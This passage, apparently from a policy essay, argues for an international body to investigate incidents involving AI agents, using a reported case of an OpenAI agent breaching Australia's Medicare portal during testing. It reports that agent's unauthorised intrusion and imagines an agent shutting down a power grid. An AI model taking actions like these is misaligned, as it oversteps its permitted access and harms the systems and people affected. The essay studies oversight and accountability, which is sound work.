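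That threshold would produce many cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. If three investigators spent two weeks on each of 100 cases, the work would take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 people for a year. An international body could employ that many people for a first review of the logs, and a full team could then investigate the few cases that were serious, repeated or disputed.

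The lack of a treaty defining a violation matters less for fact-finding than for punishment. The main cybercrime treaty, the 2001 Budapest Convention, requires countries to criminalise intentional illegal access, and it is hard to say who intended what the Medicare agent did. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. An international body could avoid these legal questions by investigating only what happened, as the proposed Joint Assessment Mechanism would for outbreaks.

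### Getting at the logs and keeping them

Evidence of an AI incident is technically easier to access than evidence of an outbreak. Investigators do not have to cross a country to find a patient, and they can copy a log without using it up. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so the body could agree on search tools and secure rooms with each of them in advance. The victim also has its own logs, which the developer cannot easily change, whereas China controlled almost all the evidence in Wuhan.

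A developer's logs contain valuable secrets, and if the company also works for its country's armed forces, the government may classify some of the logs. Investigators could work under something like the managed access rules for chemical inspections, searching the records on the company's premises and taking away only what bears on the incident. They would have to choose the searches themselves, as METR's experience with the Hugging Face records showed.

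The developer's home government could also shield it from an investigation. The US government has already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026) reports that the American ambassador, David Brat, said a later Australian online safety law would disproportionately affect American companies. There is no public evidence that the US government obstructed Australia's inquiries about Medicare, but a demand for a leading laboratory's internal records would test its cooperation more than an apology and a briefing.

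The Medicare case also shows the value of keeping records. OpenAI could find a June breach in August because it still had the records of its tests. It is now searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a year of searching would cost over $180 million, so an international body could not routinely repeat the work. Its investigators would do better to examine the records of known incidents and check samples of the searched data for incidents the company had missed.

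The victim has to preserve evidence too. The minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer government platform, so investigators would want a copy of the old server before anyone dismantled it.

### Choosing investigators and publishing their report

The investigators would need to understand how companies train and test agents, and many people with that knowledge work for those companies or hope to. A rival developer has the expertise but would benefit from a damaging report. National AI institutes are a more promising source of staff, although they depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where "those people" were in the government's November plan.

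A victim's government can also have conflicts of interest. Australia wants AI companies to train models there, partly because it believes this would give it more influence over them. Following the aviation model, Australia could lead the investigation but recruit most of the team from other countries. OpenAI and Services Australia could supply technical advisers without a vote.

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested one way to separate fact-finding from blame. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), law firm Piper Alderman's summary of the committee's final report, describes a recommendation to extend "limited-use" protection, which would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to report about unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish the company on the evidence they found. This is a reasonable compromise,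 because full immunity would let a company escape a penalty by reporting first.

The body should follow the Annex 13 reporting timetable and publish a preliminary account after 30 days. Under such a rule, Australians would have had an outside account of the Medicare breach by late October, even if the 30 days had started only when the government announced it. The body could leave details of unfixed software flaws out of its report, but it should say that it has done so.

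### What exists so far

The most prominent new arrangement is between the United States and China. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the presidents' September summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement. China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other promptly, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

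A warning line could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not an attack. The investor Stephen Wu, also quoted in the article, asks how the text will define an incident and who will be at each end of the line. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an answer.

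The Chinese and US militaries already have agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and they meet regularly to review how they have applied them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel would need comparable rules and would have to keep working in a crisis. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

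Other arrangements cover parts of an investigation, but none of them gives a foreign government a right to the evidence:

- *Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The Australian committee wants them to have "employee-like access".
- *The White House accord* of 29 September 2026, which six technology companies signed, provides for outside auditors and internal controls. It is voluntary and has no legal force.
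- *The network of national AI institutes*, which dates from 2024 and includes Australia, Britain and the United States, has concentrated on testing models. China is not a member.
- *The OECD's common reporting framework* of 2025 gives governments a shared set of questions for describing an AI incident. It does not oblige anyone to report one.

Embedded evaluators could make the most difference. An evaluator at OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, and would already have known what an ordinary test looked like. But Australia would still have had to wait for the company's email unless the evaluator had a right to tell the affected government.

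Proposals for dedicated investigators go back at least to 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the American air accident agency. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that, like ICAO, would check whether governments regulate their companies properly. Members would restrict trade with countries that failed the check.

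The United States set up a comparable body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board could not compel evidence, but in 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese intrusion. An international body would need a budget and appointments that no single government could cancel.

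### The best case for such a body

Countries that buy AI services have leverage that WHO lacked in Wuhan. China could refuse a second visit without losing access to any market, but a company that refused to open its logs could lose customers in every country that had joined the agreement. The Australian government plans a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not allow independent checks of their models or do not report incidents quickly. If Japan, Britain and the European Union adopted similar rules, developers would find it simpler to deal with one shared investigator than with several national ones.

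As a first step, the Australian committee has suggested that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the network of AI institutes. The same network could supply investigators, so the participating countries could start with a few dozen people and a common set of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting. An outside search of a company's records is harder to welcome than a reporting law, but OpenAI has already accepted a limited search in METR's inquiry.

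### How it could fail as the COVID-19 inquiries did

The Medicare breach was small, and it involved two allies and a company that admitted fault. Suppose instead that an American company's AI agent shut down part of China's electricity grid. China would want to know whether the shutdown was an accident, but the logs that could show this might also reveal what American agents can do to a power station. The US government would probably classify those logs. The same problem would arise if a Chinese company's agent shut down part of an American grid.

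An international team might receive a selection of transcripts and a briefing, much as the visitors to Wuhan received summaries of patient data. If the team called an attack unlikely on that basis, it would repeat the joint study's mistake. If it reached no conclusion, each government would keep its own version of events. An agreement among friendly countries would not help, because neither Washington nor Beijing would likely give the other's nominees access to its best laboratories.

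Investigators also could not always get logs from a developer. When a developer publishes a trained model, known as an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on private computers, and the developer has no record of what it does there. Investigators would have to trace those computers from the victim's side, as they would after any other hack, and a criminal or foreign intelligence service would have good reason to wipe them.

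An international body therefore seems feasible for accidents involving known companies and countries that want an answer, but it is much less likely to settle a dispute between the United States and China. For such a dispute, it might be worth agreeing now on a more modest exchange of evidence. A side that reported a stray agent could send the network addresses the agent had used and the exact time of each connection, and the other side could compare the list with its own logs without entering anyone's laboratory. A complete list would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but it would help the victim find and remove the agent. Sending a false list would be risky because the victim might already have records that contradicted it.
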